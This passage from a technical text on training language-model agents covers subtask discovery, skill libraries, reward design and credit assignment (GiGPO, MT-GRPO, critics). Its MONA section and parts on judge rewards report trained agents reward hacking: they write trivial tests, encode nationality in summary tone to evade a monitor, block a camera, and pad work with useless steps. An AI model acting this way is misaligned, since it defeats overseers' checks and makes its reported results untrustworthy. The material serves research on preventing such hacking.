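A language model is trained on text about databases, software and household chores, so it can suggest a sensible way to divide a task without exploring the environment. *SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) uses a language model only at the start of training. Its test environment is TextCraft, a text version of crafting in the game Minecraft, in which an agent must collect materials and make intermediate items in the right order. The agent receives a reward only for the final item.

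The language model is given 50 recorded attempts and writes two short programs, one that divides any recorded attempt into subtasks and one that checks whether the agent's inventory satisfies a given subgoal. The first program then divides about 500,000 simulated demonstrations, in which 10% of the actions are random. From these, a small "manager" network learns to propose subgoals and an "employee" network learns to reach them. Both are then trained further by reinforcement learning in a model of the game, the employee to reach subgoals and the manager to obtain the final item.

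Lu and colleagues also trained versions with other subgoals, including a hand-written set that takes the inventory after each crafted item as a subgoal.

| Subgoals used in training | Success on the final item |
|---|---|
| Written by hand | 58% |
| Written by the language model | 56% |
| None | 28% |
| Language model's, with 25% of item names swapped | 9% |
| Language model's, with all item names swapped | 2% |

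The two-point difference between hand-written and generated subgoals may be sampling error, which is about that large if each rate comes from the 1,000 attempts that the researchers set aside for testing. The gap between either version and the one without subgoals is much too big to be sampling error.

With a quarter of the names swapped for wrong ones, the agent did much worse than an agent with no subgoals, because it spent its effort on the wrong items. It reached only 29% of its subgoals, so a builder could have spotted this problem from the subgoal success rate. Wrong subgoals that are easy to reach would be harder to notice.

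Lu and colleagues' method required little use of the language model, but it also needed demonstrations. They could generate half a million because TextCraft's recipes give the correct order of steps. Most software jobs have no such recipe. A builder could instead ask an orchestrator to divide each job as it arrives. This avoids the need for a fixed splitting program but requires model calls on every job.

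### Skill libraries

An agent can reuse the subtasks from one job only if it stores them. *Voyager*, a Minecraft agent that Wang, Xie and colleagues published in 2023, established the current pattern. GPT-4 wrote a program for each new behaviour, such as making a pickaxe, and the agent saved working programs in a library. It later retrieved them by their descriptions and called them from new programs. GPT-4's weights never changed, so the agent learned only by adding to the library.

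#### SkillRL

More recent libraries often hold written advice instead of programs, and several research groups train the model along with the library. *SkillRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, to condense successful and failed attempts into short skills, each with a name, a principle and a description of when to apply it. One skill for household tasks is to secure the first of two objects before looking for the second.

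The smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, first learns to use the skills from o3's demonstrations. It then trains with GRPO and a single reward for the whole task. When success on a category of tasks is low, o3 analyzes the failures and adds or revises skills. The library grew from 55 skills to 100 during training.

On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the trained model succeeded 89.9% of the time, compared with 77.6% for ordinary GRPO. Success fell to 84.4% when the initial library was kept fixed, and to 61.7% when raw records of past attempts replaced the skills. Xia and colleagues attribute the whole 12.3-point advantage over GRPO to the skills. But without o3's demonstrations, their method reached only 65.2%, worse than GRPO with no library. Their ablations don't include a model that learns from similar demonstrations and then trains with GRPO without skills, which would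 separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of the skills.

The survey *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026) raises the same problem for this whole line of work. When only the whole task is rewarded, a higher score may come from better skills or from a better model.

#### Two methods named ARISE

*ARISE* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trains one model both to choose skills and to solve mathematics problems with them. The model ranks the skills by the probability it assigns to their text after reading the problem. After successful attempts, it writes a new skill that summarises what worked. The reward is 0 for a wrong answer, 1 for a correct answer without a skill, and 2 for a correct answer with a skill.

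With a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, was 26.8%, compared with 23.9% for GRPO. In separate ablations, removing the bonus for using a skill reduced skill use from 73% to 31% of problems and accuracy from 28.0% to 25.7%. Choosing skills at random gave 26.3% accuracy.

The bonus discourages the model from solving a problem without a skill, even when it can. If four attempts earn 2, 2, 1 and 0, the mean is 1.25, so the correct answer without a skill, which earned 1, gets a negative advantage. This did no visible harm in these mathematics tests, but a database agent might learn to use a migration skill on a job that needs only a one-line change.

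*ARISE* (Feng, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the other method of that name, treats skills as temporary help. Another model looks at the agent's recent attempts, identifies a weakness, and writes a skill that explains the desired behaviour and a rubric for judging it. The method adds the skill to the agent's prompt if few attempts satisfy the rubric, removes it as the pass rate rises, and eventually retires both the skill and its rubric. The training reward combines the rubrics with the result of the whole task. During training, the method introduced 36 rubrics and retired 21.

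Feng and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 1,728 tasks and tested it without its library of learned skills, so any improvement must lie in its weights. Its pass rate rose from 23.4% to 45.6% on SkillsBench, a set of long professional tasks, and from 41.6% to 50.6% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench. The best comparison method of the same size reached 40.2% and 46.1%. The researchers also found that a fixed pool containing every rubric from the full run did worse than one that changed with the agent, so subgoals that work well early in training may work poorly later.

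#### Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents

*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka et al., 2026) separates the two influences in the opposite way, by freezing the model and changing only the library. The agent solves physics puzzles by placing a ball and running simulations. After each batch of puzzles, a language model compares good and bad attempts and updates a library of skills and common mistakes. The researchers then freeze the library and test the agent on new versions of the puzzles.

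On a puzzle with a catapult, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 11% of the time when it could experiment but remembered nothing between puzzles. It succeeded 62.9% of the time with retrieved records of earlier attempts and 82.7% with the learned skills. GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model, improved from 6% to 100% on one of the two hardest puzzles and from 0% to 76% on the other.

Chandra and colleagues also compared the library with GRPO, which changes the model's weights. After equal amounts of practice, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 23.3% of one type of puzzle with a library and 20% after GRPO training. On another type, it solved 12% with a library and 6% after GRPO. GRPO caught up after 3.2 times as much practice on the first type and 1.5 times as much on the second, so a library seems most useful when the model can make only a few attempts.

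Most of these skills are not full subtasks because they have no defined end and no reward of their own. They do include conditions for when their advice applies, which resemble an initiation set. To train a subagent on "update the callers", a builder would still have to define when the subtask ends and how to reward it.

### Subtasks inside a trained model

A model that has learned to predict the actions of skilled agents may already represent their subgoals internally. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) looks for these subgoals in small models trained from scratch. The training data come from agents that visit coloured places in a given order, either in a grid world or as a simulated four-legged robot. The data contain no rewards or subgoal labels.

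They find and use the subgoals in three stages:

1. They train a model to predict each next action and observation, and then freeze it.
2. They add a controller that changes the frozen model's internal activations. The controller holds a code z and, at each step, mixes in a newly sampled code z̃ according to zₜ = βₜz̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ)zₜ₋₁. It learns by predicting the recorded actions, with a penalty on how much information the code carries. During this stage it can see the whole recording, including what happens later.
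3. They replace the part that looks ahead with a policy that sees only the past, and train that policy with reinforcement learning. It chooses a new code only when β signals a switch.

After the second stage, β stayed near 0 most of the time and jumped towards 1 almost exactly when the recorded agent changed its destination. The controller had found, without any labels, where subtasks begin and end. In the third stage, the researchers set tasks with longer sequences of destinations in new orders and gave a reward only for completing the whole sequence. Sampling individual actions from the original model produced a success about once in a million attempts, so GRPO had nothing to learn from. Choosing codes instead achieved a high success rate.

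Freezing the model was essential. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained the model and the controller together, the controller usually switched once at the start and never again, much like an option that lasts the whole episode. They note that option-critic methods often fail in practice too.

The environments suit this approach because every task is a sequence of visits to separate places, and the recorded agents already knew how to make each visit. Software work rarely has such clear boundaries, and these experiments did not involve a language model. For now, a builder can use the method to discover subtasks from a large set of expert recordings, provided that the experts were working through subtasks.

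### Testing a split

Whichever source the subtasks come from, a builder can test the division before spending much on training.

#### Can a program check the result?

In TextCraft, a subgoal such as "six planks" is easy to check because the state is a list of items. A subgoal such as "understand the schema" has no result to check, but the builder can change it to "write a file that lists every table, column and relation" and compare the file with the database. If the only possible check is another model's opinion, as with Feng and colleagues' rubrics, the builder should first measure how often that opinion agrees with the result of the whole task. Subtasks that pass equally often whether the whole task succeeds or fails give little useful guidance.

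#### Can the agent reach the starting states?

In TextCraft, the employee made most of its mistakes when it began from an unfamiliar inventory, often because an earlier subtask had left too many items or the wrong ones. When Lu and colleagues gave it a fixed list of achievable, hand-written subgoals and no manager to change the plan, it succeeded 24% of the time. With the same kind of subgoals and a trained manager, it succeeded 58% of the time.

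For the database agent, the builder could run the migration stage 100 times with the current model and save every final state. If 40 of those states contain missing rows or leftover tables, and the caller-updating stage has trained only on flawless migrations, its training doesn't match the states it will start from. The builder can add the saved states to that stage's training set or move the boundary between the two stages.

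#### How much must pass across the boundary?

A boundary works best where the next subtask needs only a short description of the work so far. If the boundary falls between migrating the data and updating the callers, the agent has to pass on the new column names, the time format and any changed identifiers, which might fill a page. If it fell between the twentieth and twenty-first callers, the agent would also have to pass on half-finished edits, the names of new helper functions and the reasons for choosing them.

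The builder can test a subtask boundary and its handover note without training anything. Starting from the same saved machine state, the agent attempts the second subtask several times with only the handover note and several times with the full history. If it does much better with the history, the note leaves out something important or the boundary is in the wrong place. TextCraft is an easy case because the inventory and the list of recipes contain everything the next subtask needs.

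#### Will other tasks use it?

Whether discovering subtasks is worth the compute depends on how often they are reused. If finding a set of subtasks takes 500 GPU-hours and saves 50 on each later job, the builder recovers the compute after ten jobs. The saving depends on how similar the jobs are. On the catapult puzzle, skills that Chandra and colleagues combined from three easier puzzles raised success from 11% to 44%, about half of what the puzzle's own skills achieved. On another puzzle, success was 50.0% with skills from the right level, 12.0% with no skills, and 9.3% with skills from the wrong level.

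A builder should test each subtask on a few jobs that weren't used to choose it. For example, finding every place where code reads a table is likely to be useful in many database migrations, but converting one company's old date format probably isn't, and may be better left inside a larger subtask.

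## Giving each subtask its own reward

Each subtask needs a reward. The reward can come from a program that checks the result, a model that judges the work, a share of the reward for the whole task's outcome, or an overseer's forecast of whether the subtask will help later.

| Source | What it measures | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Whether the result meets conditions that somebody wrote down | Anything nobody wrote down | Engineering time for each type of subtask, then very little per attempt |
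| Judge model | How good the work looks in the transcript | Faults that the transcript doesn't reveal | A model call for each action or stage |
| Share of the outcome | Whether attempts containing this work succeed | Which part of the work mattered, unless there are many attempts | Running the rest of the task |
| Overseer's forecast | Whether the step seems likely to help later | Good steps that the overseer doesn't understand, and bad ones that look good | Attention from a person or a strong model |

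The database agent's migration script can be evaluated in several ways. A program can count the rows in both databases. A judge can read the script and notice that it skips rows with empty fields. The builder can estimate the script's effect on the outcome by running the remaining stages ten times from the finished migration. If the test suite passes in four of those runs, the reward is 0.4. An overseer who knows the new database can read the script and predict whether storing local times will cause trouble.

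### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

Updating 40 callers takes many turns, so a builder may want to reward progress within the stage. Suppose the agent earns 0.1 each time it updates a caller and 1 when the test suite passes. Finishing the job earns 40 × 0.1 + 1 = 5. But the agent could instead keep updating one caller and undoing the change. In 200 turns it would collect the bonus 100 times, for a total of 10, without finishing the job.

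*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts a 1998 experiment in which an agent riding a simulated bicycle received a reward for riding towards its goal but no penalty for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give a form of bonus that an agent can't collect by going in circles. The builder assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, and adds this reward to each move from s to s′:

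γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let the potential be 0.1 times the number of updated callers. Starting with none updated, the loop of updating one caller and undoing the change now earns nothing:

| | Plain bonus | Potential-based, γ = 1 | Potential-based, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the caller | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.99 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.099 |
| Undo the change | 0 | −0.1 | 0.99 × 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 |
| Total, discounted to the start | 0.1 | 0 | 0.099 − 0.99 × 0.1 = 0 |

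Over any attempt of T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, and the discounted extra rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero when the task ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which doesn't depend on what the agent does. Every policy's value from a given state changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best.

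The zero at the end matters because it means the last step of a failed attempt subtracts the reward collected so far. Without it, an agent that gives up after 39 callers would keep 3.9, which is most of the reward for a successful attempt.

This cancellation makes the method useless for the simplest form of GRPO. With γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, every attempt in a group gets the same extra total, −Φ(s₀), which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's mean, so the advantages don't change. Shaping can help only an algorithm that assigns credit within an attempt. Hu and colleagues' progress reward could separate eight failed attempts because, unlike shaping, it changed the goal of training.

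Even when shaping helps, it works like a head start. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial Q-values are based on the potential. The ideal potential is the optimal value function, but, as with the pseudo-rewards in the two-door example, this is what the agent is trying to learn. Ng and colleagues used rough estimates instead. In a grid where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, their potential depended on how many flags it had already collected.

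According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler reward bonuses that can change the best policy.

### Scoring every action with a judge

Some work, such as a draft solution to a mathematics problem, is hard for a program to check before the final answer. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026) presents MAPPA, a method for training several agents that work in sequence, each with its own weights. A larger model scores every action from 0 to 10. It receives the agent's role, its input, its output and the results of any code it ran. It receives the correct answer only when it scores the last agent's final action.

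MAPPA adds the scores of later actions to each action's own score, then normalises the totals across the whole training batch. GRPO's comparison within a group fits less well here because the second agent's input depends on what the first agent wrote, so that input can differ between two attempts at the same problem.

In the mathematics experiment, one agent drafts a solution, another can write and run code, and a third gives the answer. Li, Ren and Yan trained the agents on 512 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and tested them on the 30 AIME problems from 2025 and 32 problems from the easier AMC.

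| Model used for all three agents | AIME, before → after | AMC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 24.2% → 29.2% | 60.9% → 78.1% |
| 4 billion parameters | 49.2% → 66.7% | 78.1% → 85.9% |

The agents tried each problem four times, so the 5-point gain on AIME is six more correct answers out of 120, and the 17.5-point gain is 21 more. Each result comes from a single training run and uses the checkpoint that scored best on that test, which probably inflates the gains. The only baseline is the same agents before training. Without a comparison run that rewards only the final answer, we can't tell how much the scores for individual actions helped.

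The judge found faults that a simple program would miss. In a data science task, an agent listed the columns to process before it created two new ones, so its code silently dropped them. A check that the output files existed would have missed this, but the judge noticed and gave the agent 6 out of 10. However, the judge gave 8 out of 10 to an agent that had the right idea for a geometry problem but abandoned it and got stuck. That grade may be fair for the reasoning, but it is a poor guide to whether the next agent can use the result.

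A judge's preferences can also distort training. On held-out data science tasks, the agents succeeded in 12 of 24 attempts before training, 16 after 11 passes through the training tasks, and 14 after 21 passes. They kept their gains on tasks that required predicting a number but lost them on tasks that required predicting a category. The judge had scored the number tasks 0.5 to 1.8 points higher than the category tasks throughout, and Li, Ren and Yan suspect that the agents learned to exploit this difference.

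A mathematics run required roughly 3,000 to 10,000 judge calls, which cost an estimated $50 to $150. Training took 8 to 12 hours on eight GPUs, and waiting for the judge was the main bottleneck.

Li, Ren and Yan also propose a way for the judge to divide the outcome of the whole task among its actions, though they haven't tested it. The judge would start with the final result, decide how much of it the last action explains, and pass the rest back to the action before it. A careful step that made no difference to the result would receive little from this part of the reward.

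### Checking stages with a proof assistant

Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, combine an outcome reward with rewards for stages and penalties for individual steps. They write the stage conditions in Lean, a proof assistant, which is a programming language that can check proofs mechanically. Each attempt goes through four steps:

1. The agent explores the machine, writes a plan and carries it out.
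2. A large model translates the plan into stages in Lean, with conditions that must hold before and after each stage.
3. A model assigns each step of the attempt to a stage.
4. Lean or Python code checks the conditions that a program can decide, and a judge model decides the rest.

Lean can reliably combine these conditions into a verdict on the stage, but the verdict still depends on the language models that wrote the conditions, divided up the attempt and judged some of the evidence. Wang and colleagues had another model, Claude Fable 5.1, review 1,200 training attempts. It found errors in 8.0% of the conditions, 6.2% of the stage assignments and 4.8% of the stage rewards. The researchers checked 180 of these reviews by hand and disagreed with one.

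The outcome reward and the stage reward are each 1 for success and −1 for failure. Each step receives the outcome reward plus half of its stage's reward if the attempt succeeds, or plus a fifth of it if the attempt fails.

| | Stage passed | Stage failed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task succeeded | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Whole task failed | −0.8 | −1.2 |

So a failed attempt that passes its stages can't earn more than a successful attempt that fails them. If a step does nothing useful, such as running the same command for the third time in a row, its reward drops to −1 or lower. These additions apply only when every attempt in the group fails or at least 75% succeed. In all other groups, the reward depends only on the outcome.

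The method then compares each step with steps from the same stage in other attempts. Suppose every attempt at the database move fails, but half of them pass the schema stage, and all take the same number of steps there. Ordinary GRPO would provide no training signal. With stage rewards, steps in the schema stage get −0.8 in the attempts that pass it and −1.2 in the others. The mean is −1 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the small stage reward count as much as a difference in outcome would. A wrong stage reward therefore has a large effect in groups with no successful attempt to counter it.

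After full training, a model with 9 billion parameters solved 64.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, up from 44.0%. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 16.1% to 29.5%. A stronger model with 27 billion parameters improved from 83.0% to 84.2% on SWE-bench Verified and from 69.6% to 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

Wang and colleagues also compared Lean4AgenticRL with outcome-only GRPO in a shorter experiment on software repairs. GRPO improved for 15 updates, then fell back to about its starting level by the 20th. Lean4AgenticRL improved over all 30 updates. This comparison is better evidence for stage rewards than MAPPA's comparison with untrained agents, but Lean4AgenticRL also changes how GRPO compares steps, and the researchers did not test the two changes separately.

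In a test without the penalties for useless steps, the agent scored 49.4% after 30 updates instead of 56.0%, and it repeated commands 66.8% more often than before training. It had learned to satisfy the judge with useless steps. For example, if a stage condition required repeated attempts at a fix, an agent could meet it by running the same test several times.

Training the larger model took 240 hours on 64 GPUs. Each update used 1,024 attempts, and each attempt needed its own Lean translation and stage labels.

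### Replacing later rewards with approval

An agent can also exploit several stages together. Suppose the database agent writes the tests for its own callers. If rewards for passing those tests also reinforce the earlier step of writing them, the agent can learn to write easy tests. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking, meaning an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to earn a high reward. Potential-based shaping doesn't prevent it, because a hack that is the best policy under the original reward is still the best after shaping.

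MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It changes what the agent maximises at each step:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning: immediate reward + expected later rewards
- MONA: immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is an estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what happens. It plays the same role as the pseudo-reward on a door, but comes from the overseer's forecast. An agent can still learn to prepare for later steps if the overseer can see why the preparation helps. The agent has no incentive to write easy tests, because passing them later adds nothing to the reward for writing them.

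Farquhar and colleagues compared two training methods in two experiments with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning let the reward for the second step affect training on the first.

In the first experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning began writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. This model earned a higher training reward than the MONA model, but its code did worse on hidden tests.

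In the second, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, a model that relies on cash flow can average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA model came close to this limit. The other model exceeded it by hiding the nationality in the tone of its summaries, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never detected this.

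A third experiment used a small grid in which an agent was meant to push only one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in one. When Farquhar and colleagues let the agent optimise over more steps, it hacked more often.

#### What MONA gives up

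A MONA agent won't learn a good strategy if the overseer can't see its value. Farquhar and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They prove that MONA would find the best policy if the overseer's approval were perfect. Their experiments don't measure how much performance MONA would lose on a long, realistic task. They advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking they thought developers could still detect and fix.

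MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming experiment, the model could have written code that returned the expected answer to each test. If a whole stage counts as one step, everything the agent does within that stage is open to such hacks.

The approval also must not depend on results. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the reward for its decision as the approval. The summaries again contained hidden signals of nationality, because the agent learned which tone would influence the frozen copy. Similarly, if a builder rewards a migration script based on ten runs of the later stages, the agent might learn to write scripts that exploit the weaknesses of whichever model finishes the job.

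#### A partial replication

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) returned to the camera experiment. Using the original researchers' released data, Heath confirmed that the ordinary agent hacked the task 91.5% of the time and the MONA agent never did, but did not repeat the neural-network training that produced these figures.

Heath then replaced the perfect approval with predictions from small trained classifiers. The best such agent never hacked the task, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, versus 99.9% under perfect approval. The new runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the originals. An agent that rarely completes the task has little chance to hack it, so this isn't good evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath did not repeat the experiments with language models.

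### Rewards for the database move

Training each stage only on its own reward already implements the short-sighted half of MONA. The other half, approval, has to cover what the local checks leave out.

| Stage | Main reward | What the builder should add |
|---|---|---|
| Map the schema | A program compares the map with the tables, columns and relations in the database | Approval for recording what the columns mean, including time zones |
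| Write the migration | A program runs the script on a copy and compares rows and sampled values | Approval for the choice of time format |
| Update the callers | A program tests each caller against the new database | A potential based on the number that pass |
| Pass the test suite | The outcome of the whole task | Protection against changes to the tests |

In the migration, a program that requires identical values in both databases would penalize a script that correctly converts local times to universal time. An engineer could review one script, judge that the new database will need universal time, and add the conversion to the check. The program could then test every later attempt for the conversion with little extra work.

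The builder should supply the list of 40 callers, since an agent that makes its own list can leave out the difficult ones. The potential also needs an algorithm that gives credit to individual turns. If the algorithm computes only one advantage per attempt, the builder would instead need a bonus that changes the goal, such as a small reward for the share of callers that work at the end. Counting them only at the end stops the agent from earning the bonus repeatedly by undoing and redoing its work.

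## Assigning credit to turns and steps in a single trajectory

A builder can keep one policy and one task and still assign credit for the result more finely, by giving each turn of a trajectory (or rollout) its own advantage. GRPO gives every turn in a trajectory the same advantage. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this in ALFWorld, the household simulation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and looked at actions that several rollouts had taken from the same state. At the peak, more than 40% of these actions received a positive advantage in one rollout and a negative one in another. After these opposing advantages cancelled out, less than 20% of the learning signal was left.

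A finer signal can come from comparing actions taken from the same state, rewards for single turns, a trained critic, or milestones.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, keep GRPO's comparison of whole rollouts and add a comparison of single steps. Their method, GiGPO, starts with GRPO's advantage for rollout i, written Aᴱᵢ: the rollout's total reward minus the group's mean, divided by F, which is either the group's standard deviation or simply 1. GiGPO then searches the group for moments when the environment was in the same state. For each of these moments it adds up the rewards that came afterwards, discounted by how long they took to arrive:

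Rᵢ,ₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The step advantage compares this sum with its average over all visits to the same state, and the final advantage combines both levels:

Aˢᵢ,ₜ = (Rᵢ,ₜ − mean over visits to the state) / F

Aᵢ,ₜ = Aᴱᵢ + ωAˢᵢ,ₜ

The weight ω is normally 1.

#### A worked example

Four attempts at the database move reach the same state, in which the schema map is complete and correct. Each then does something different. The agent earns 0.5 when its script copies every row and another 1 when the test suite passes. With γ = 0.95 and F = 1, the action at the shared state gets these advantages:

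| Action at the shared state | What follows | Total reward | GRPO | GiGPO step term | GiGPO total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look at sample rows | Rows copied 2 turns later, then a missed caller, tests fail | 0.5 | −0.125 | +0.217 | +0.092 |
| 2. Write the script at once | Rows copied after 20 turns, tests pass after 40 | 1.5 | +0.875 | +0.073 | +0.948 |
| 3. Adapt an old script | Rows copied after 20 turns, tests fail | 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.055 | −0.180 |
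| 4. Read log files | No turns left, nothing copied | 0 | −0.625 | −0.235 | −0.860 |

Looking at sample rows was a good step because it led to a working script in two turns instead of 20. GRPO still penalizes it because the agent missed the caller much later. In GiGPO, the discounted reward after this step is 0.95² × 0.5 = 0.451, and the average for the four actions is 0.235. The difference of 0.216 more than offsets the penalty of 0.125. No other rollout visited the state in which the agent missed the caller, so that turn's step term is zero and it keeps the full −0.125.

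The example depends on the reward for copying the rows. If the only reward were 1 for passing the tests, every action in a failed rollout would be followed by a total of 0. No total can be lower, so GiGPO could never give such an action a positive step term. Looking at the sample rows would then get −0.25 from GRPO and about −0.28 from GiGPO. Wang and colleagues show a real failed rollout from ALFWorld that had completed two milestones. GRPO gave every action in it −2.50, and GiGPO gave one of the milestones −4.00 because it compared that step with steps from successful rollouts.

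With a pass-or-fail reward, GiGPO mostly helps separate good and bad steps within successful rollouts. In Feng and colleagues' example from WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the agent opens the wrong product, goes back to the search results and opens the right one. It makes both choices from the same page, but the reward comes sooner after the second choice, so GiGPO gives that one more credit.

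#### How often states repeat

GiGPO needs no extra rollouts or models. In ALFWorld, matching states and computing the step terms took 0.54 seconds of a roughly 363-second training iteration, or 0.15%. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model and F = 1, GiGPO's success rate was 86.1% on ALFWorld and 67.4% on WebShop, compared with 72.8% and 56.8% for GRPO.

More than 65% of the states in ALFWorld training occurred more than once in a group, because a simulated house has few rooms and objects and an untrained agent often returns to states it has already visited. In a software repository, two attempts rarely have the same files and command output after the first few turns. A state that occurs only once has no step term, so that step gets only GRPO's advantage.

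Two steps can also start from the same environment state and still not be comparable. For example, some rollouts may read the database's documentation early, which leads them to choose a more ambitious script and helps them repair it later. GiGPO would credit the script for the benefit of reading the documentation. Zhang proves that when a hidden factor affects both the choice of action and the result, records of text, actions and results may not be enough to determine whether an action helped or hurt. Restoring one saved state and trying both actions from it gives an unbiased comparison, but each trial requires running the rest of the task again.

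#### Similar states instead of identical ones

ProxMO, the method of Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization*, replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. For turn t of a rollout, it compares the text of the state with the states of the other rollouts at turn t. It measures similarity by shared words, with rare words counting for more. The baseline for the step is then a weighted average of the later rewards in all the rollouts, where the weight of rollout j is proportional to

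exp(similarityⱼ / 0.1)

A state with a similarity of 0.9 therefore gets 37% of the weight of an identical one, and a state with a similarity of 0.5 gets less than 1%. The average includes the rollout's own reward, so a state unlike any other has a step advantage near zero, much as in GiGPO.

Word similarity is a rough guide to whether two states are equally promising. "Copied 40 of 40 tables" and "copied 39 of 40 tables" are almost the same text, but only the first describes a finished copy. Rollouts are also compared by turn number, so one that reaches a state a turn late isn't compared with the others at that state.

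ProxMO reached 90.6% on ALFWorld and 67.1% on WebShop with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, while GiGPO reached 85.2% and 62.3% in the same researchers' tests. Training with ProxMO took 1.09% longer than with GRPO.

ProxMO also enlarges the advantage of successes on hard tasks and shrinks that of failures on easy ones. Fang and colleagues report that removing this adjustment lowered performance on every type of household task. But with their published settings, a single success in a group of eight counts only 1.4% more, and the effect is smaller in groups with more successes. Removing such a small adjustment seems unlikely to cause a consistent drop, so the drop may be variation between training runs. The similarity comparison probably accounts for most of ProxMO's gain.

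### Adding rewards for single turns

If a program or a judge can grade individual turns, the builder has to decide how to combine those grades with the outcome. The simplest way is to add everything up and give the total to GRPO, but then a good search and a wrong answer in the same rollout share one number again. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure and Credit Assignment*, keep them apart. Their method, MT-GRPO, computes one advantage from the turn rewards, Aᴵ, and another from the outcome, Aᴼ. In a task with K turns, turn k receives

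Aₖ = Aᴵₖ + αAᴵₖ₊₁ + … + αᴷ⁻ᵏAᴼ

where α, between 0 and 1, reduces the influence of later turns. In a task with one search and one answer, the search gets Aᴵ + αAᴼ and the answer gets Aᴼ. A search that finds the right page (+1) before a wrong answer (−1) ends up with +0.5 if α is 0.5, and the answer gets the full −1.

Wei and colleagues tested this two-turn task with a 7-billion-parameter model, trivia questions and a Wikipedia search engine. The agent earned turn rewards for a working tool call and for search results that contained the answer. MT-GRPO answered 50.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5% for GRPO with the same rewards added together. Since both used the same rewards, the difference comes from how they assigned credit. GRPO with only the outcome reward fell to 0%, and its agent stopped making working searches.

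To compare turn rewards fairly, MT-GRPO samples a group of G actions from every state it reaches, which takes Gᴷ⁻¹ rollouts for K turns. With groups of eight, two turns need 8 rollouts and five turns need 4,096. Every rollout must also have the same number of turns.

For longer searches, Wei and colleagues switched to PPO, whose critic can use a reward at any turn without a tree of rollouts. A large open model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged each turn. Across seven question sets, with up to four turns per question, accuracy averaged 44.7% with separate turn rewards, 42.9% with the rewards added together and 43.2% with the outcome reward alone. The gain is much smaller than in the two-turn test, where the baselines had trained badly.

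They also split each rollout into single turns and trained on each turn as a separate task. With the same kinds of turn reward, accuracy was only 29.3%. These agents often earned high rewards for their turns but low rewards for their final answers.

### Learning to predict success

A critic is a network that estimates the value V(s), like the one PPO trains. If it is accurate, the difference between its estimates before and after a turn shows how much the turn helped:

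δₖ = rₖ + γV(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ)

In the earlier database example, the agent's chance of success rose from 30% to 60% when it produced a working script and fell to 5% when it deleted a table. With γ = 1, the stretch of work that produced the script gets a credit of +0.30 and the deletion gets −0.55. Unlike GiGPO, the critic can credit a good step in a failed rollout even when the only reward is pass or fail.

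But the critic may be wrong. PPO therefore mixes its estimates with what actually happened later:

Aₖ = δₖ + γλAₖ₊₁

With λ = 0, the advantage depends entirely on the critic's next estimate. With λ = 1, it depends on the final result, so the good script's advantage in the failed rollout is 0 − 0.30 = −0.30. With λ = 0.9 and ten turns between the script and the deletion, the later loss lowers the script's advantage by about 0.19, to roughly +0.11.

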